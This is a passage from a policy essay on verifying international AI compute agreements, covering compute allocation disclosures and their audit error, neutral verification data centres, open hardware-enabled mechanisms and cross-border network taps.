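Lost speed could be the largest of these costs. Recomputation works best when calculations are repeatable, and a commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* argues that requiring this for every kind of job would slow most real work. DeepSeek has reportedly avoided the slowdown for one model, but doing the same for all the software in a data centre would be much harder. If repeatable calculations slowed the chips by 5%, the owner would need about 5.3% more chips to do the same work, and the extra chips would probably cost several times as much as the verification hardware. The commenter adds that the slowdown would give owners a reason to move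 important work to unmonitored machines.

A requirement to install the hardware would settle who pays once an agreement exists, because the cost would fall on everyone who builds a data centre. The research has to come earlier. Plan A's authors put the chance of their plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Suppose the research costs $50 million and the agreement would be impossible without it. At odds of 5%, the research would pay for itself if the agreement was worth more than

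$50 million ÷ 0.05 = $1 billion

That sum is small compared with the harm Plan A predicts from an unrestrained race. Even sceptics who think an agreement unlikely could reasonably support the research if they believe the tools would work.

### The missing one per cent

Plan A also assumes that about 99% of the world's AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. Independent evidence for this is incomplete, since Epoch AI estimates its public database covers less than half of the total. Governments would have to rely on declarations and intelligence for the rest.

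Even if the assumption is right, 1% would leave 100,000 chips outside the system for every 10 million H100s in the world, enough to reach California's threshold in about a month. Kokotajlo expects a secret project with smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones, but he doesn't claim that it couldn't train a regulated model. Hidden computing on this scale might be tolerable under an agreement to slow the leading developers, but not under a ban on all runs above a threshold.

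In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that better monitoring would not give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power changed. He also argues that verification cannot remove the need for trust, because the parties would still rely on initial declarations, inspectors and whoever settled their disputes. That objection is fair, but nuclear treaties relied on these things too. Verification tools can reduce how much each side has to take on trust, which may be enough when both already want an agreement.

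### Reporting how companies divide their computing

Verified compute allocation disclosures would need much less new hardware. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed them on 10 November as a first step towards slowing AI research. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how they would work:

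1. The company logs every job, including the chips it used, for how long, who ran it and on what data.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and separates work that makes AI more capable from other work, such as serving customers. It also estimates how much computing capacity stood idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
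4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In their example, a company devotes 66% of its computing to making AI more capable, and a slowdown reduces this to 20%. Kokotajlo has suggested a similar rule that would reserve at least 80% of computing for customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with domestic limits and moving to international ones as early as possible.

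Dean and Larsen accept that this basic procedure could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even against a company trying hard to mislead the auditor. The 6% figure is an estimate for a future system, not a result from audits of real companies.

A 6% error would matter more under some rules than others. If the error is 6% of all the company's computing, a developer that reported using 20% for capabilities work might be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. That is still far below 66%, so the audit could confirm that a large slowdown had happened. The audit would be much less useful for enforcing a threshold on a single run, because 6% of Colossus 2's computing would reach California's threshold in about 17 days.

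The published sample can catch large errors in classification. Dean and Larsen suggest about 30 projects, chosen in proportion to the computing they use. If a tenth of the computing in this category really went to capabilities work, the chance that the sample would miss all of it is

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04, or 4%

If only 2% was misclassified, the chance of missing it would be 55%. Both figures assume that a reader could recognize a misclassified project from its description, and Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. A test of a model's coding ability, for example, might serve as a safety check and also show researchers how to improve the model, and measuring the test's power use or network traffic would not show why it was run.

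The auditor would also have to find computing that the company did not report. Lifland counts this as half of the auditor's job, because a developer could report its known chips honestly and do forbidden work on others. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about work on outside computers. They want the reports to carry legal liability, first through the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later through financial disclosures or a dedicated law. Executives would then have a personal reason to check the figures. But if the company chose and paid its auditor, this would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

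### Neutral machines, a new agency and open designs

To a rival state, an auditor with access to every log would look much like a spy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) proposes a way to check the work without handing over the logs. Countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and create a separate data centre that both sides had verified. The country being checked would bring encrypted records there, and the machines would release only the answer both sides had agreed to share. According to the paper, this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

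RAND estimates, in figures cited by IFP, that a small data centre secure enough to protect model weights from foreign spies would cost $37–50 million, and a full-scale one $277–345 million. These figures are for a facility serving one government. A neutral facility for two rivals would probably cost more, because it would need duplicate equipment, guards from both sides and a site that each could inspect. Even the higher figure is modest compared with the cost of a frontier data centre, and the parties could share it.

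In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI. Under a companion treaty, only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. The treaty would give the agency more influence than inspections alone, but its power would depend on the few countries that make the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit training compute and track chips. Verification could leak sensitive information, according to the paper.

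Other proposals would put the verifier's tool next to the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for changes to AI hardware that help outsiders monitor or control its use. One such design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), is open. A separate processor would monitor each AI chip and enforce agreed rules, and a protective enclosure would guard against tampering. Anyone could study the design, which addresses one objection to Nvidia's private firmware. But publishing the design would not prove that the finished chip matches it, and whoever approved new rules could change what every chip was allowed to do.

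The table compares the proposals. Entries in italics are inferences from how a proposal would work.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who builds | Who holds the tool | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's consortium | Government, industry and donors | Companies, government and non-profit teams | *Consortium partners during tests* | *Consortium and red teams; a treaty would need its own rule* |
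| Plan A | *Data-centre owners, through building costs* | *Hardware companies* | *Data centres, under national rules* | All participating countries |
| Compute disclosures | *AI company, at least for its records* | AI company | AI company | Auditor, then the public |
| Neutral data centre | *The rival states* | *The rival states together* | *Both states* | Both states, but only the agreed answer |
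| International AI Agency | *Member states* | *Member states or their suppliers* | *National regulators and the agency* | The agency |
| FlexHEG | *Chip buyers, through the price* | *Chip makers, from an open design* | *The chip's owner* | *Whoever the agreed rules name* |

All of these arrangements combine public and private roles. In most of them, companies do much of the building, and states or auditors read the results. Only the disclosure proposal leaves the tool entirely with the party being checked. It is also the proposal a single country could introduce soonest.

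### Six questions for any proposal

The division of work does not settle whether a rival would accept the results. Six further questions apply whether the supplier is a ministry or a start-up:

1. Who may inspect the design? FlexHEG would open it to everybody, whereas a commercial supplier may want to keep it secret.
2. Who holds the keys? Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* explains how customers can check its evidence without relying on Lucid, but the chain of certificates still ends with the chip maker.
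3. Who sees the raw data? An auditor of compute disclosures might see users' names and training data, while a neutral data centre would keep these from the verifier.
4. Who can switch the tool off? This includes anyone who can disable it with an update.
5. Who is liable? A faulty tool could leak secrets, stop a data centre or lead to a false accusation.
6. What does a state without chip makers get? Belfield's plan would offer it chips in return for regulation. Plan A would extend to countries with major AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain, which leaves the position of the others unclear.

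### One network tap in each country

Suppose the United States and China each declare that one data centre runs only inference, and agree to tap the cables that connect it to the outside world. Taps on those cables are cheap enough that the price is unlikely to stop the agreement, but the answers to the six questions might.

Both sides would need the full design before either installed anything. The system described in Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes this easier, because the only components both sides must trust are analogue ones that inspectors can examine, and each side can supply its own digital parts. An American start-up could therefore supply the American processors for both sites, as long as it did not insist on supplying the Chinese ones or keeping the common design secret.

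Each government would hold the keys for the processors it supplied. Neither government would have to rely on certificates from Nvidia or Huawei to accept the hashes, which is the main advantage of a tap over the attestation already on sale. The keys would have to be inaccessible to the host, and nobody should be able to change a processor's software remotely. An update would require the same inspection as a new device.

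The raw traffic would stay with the host, which would have to store its customers' messages until the audit ended. Privacy laws in some customers' countries might forbid this, so the agreement would need a limit on storage and a rule for traffic that the host could not legally keep.

Control of the off switch is the most difficult issue. The proposed gateway rewrites every outgoing packet, so a fault in it could cut the data centre off from its users. A host would naturally want a bypass. Yet over a single link of 100 gigabits a second, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in

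8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 80 seconds

Even a brief bypass could defeat the purpose of the tap. The verifier would want the link to close whenever the tap failed, but the verifier could then shut down the site by sabotaging its own processor. A spare gateway would make accidental shutdowns rarer. A tap in each country would discourage sabotage, because a government that shut down its rival's data centre would risk having its own shut down.

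The two governments would also have to decide what counts as proof of cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that a prover can cheat more safely if it can blame every discrepancy on a fault, and that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. If one honest job in 1,000 failed to match its rerun, as in the earlier example, an honest site that had 300 jobs audited each month would show a false mismatch in about three months of the year. The agreement should therefore set out what happens after a mismatch, perhaps starting with another rerun and ending with an inspection of the machines.

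Each state would probably have to accept financial liability for the equipment it supplied, even if a company built it. Lucid's implied value of $104 million is about 1% of the site's $10 billion cost, so a start-up of that size could not compensate the owner for a long shutdown or the theft of a frontier model. Insurance might cover an accidental fault, but insurers could find it hard to price the risk of sabotage by a foreign government.

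Other countries would have a direct interest in the result, since American and Chinese developers also use data centres abroad. A country such as Malaysia makes no advanced AI chips, but it could build or buy the digital parts of an edge tap without help from the chip industry. It could ask for a share of the results and the right to add its own processor to the splitters in return for allowing taps in its data centres.

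### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have a forum where they could discuss such a test. Axios reported that Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The next exchange was due by November.

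IFP recommends that the two sides use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. As of early December, neither government was known to have agreed to share a design, admit the other's equipment or fund a joint test. An incident channel requires none of these, because each side decides what to report.
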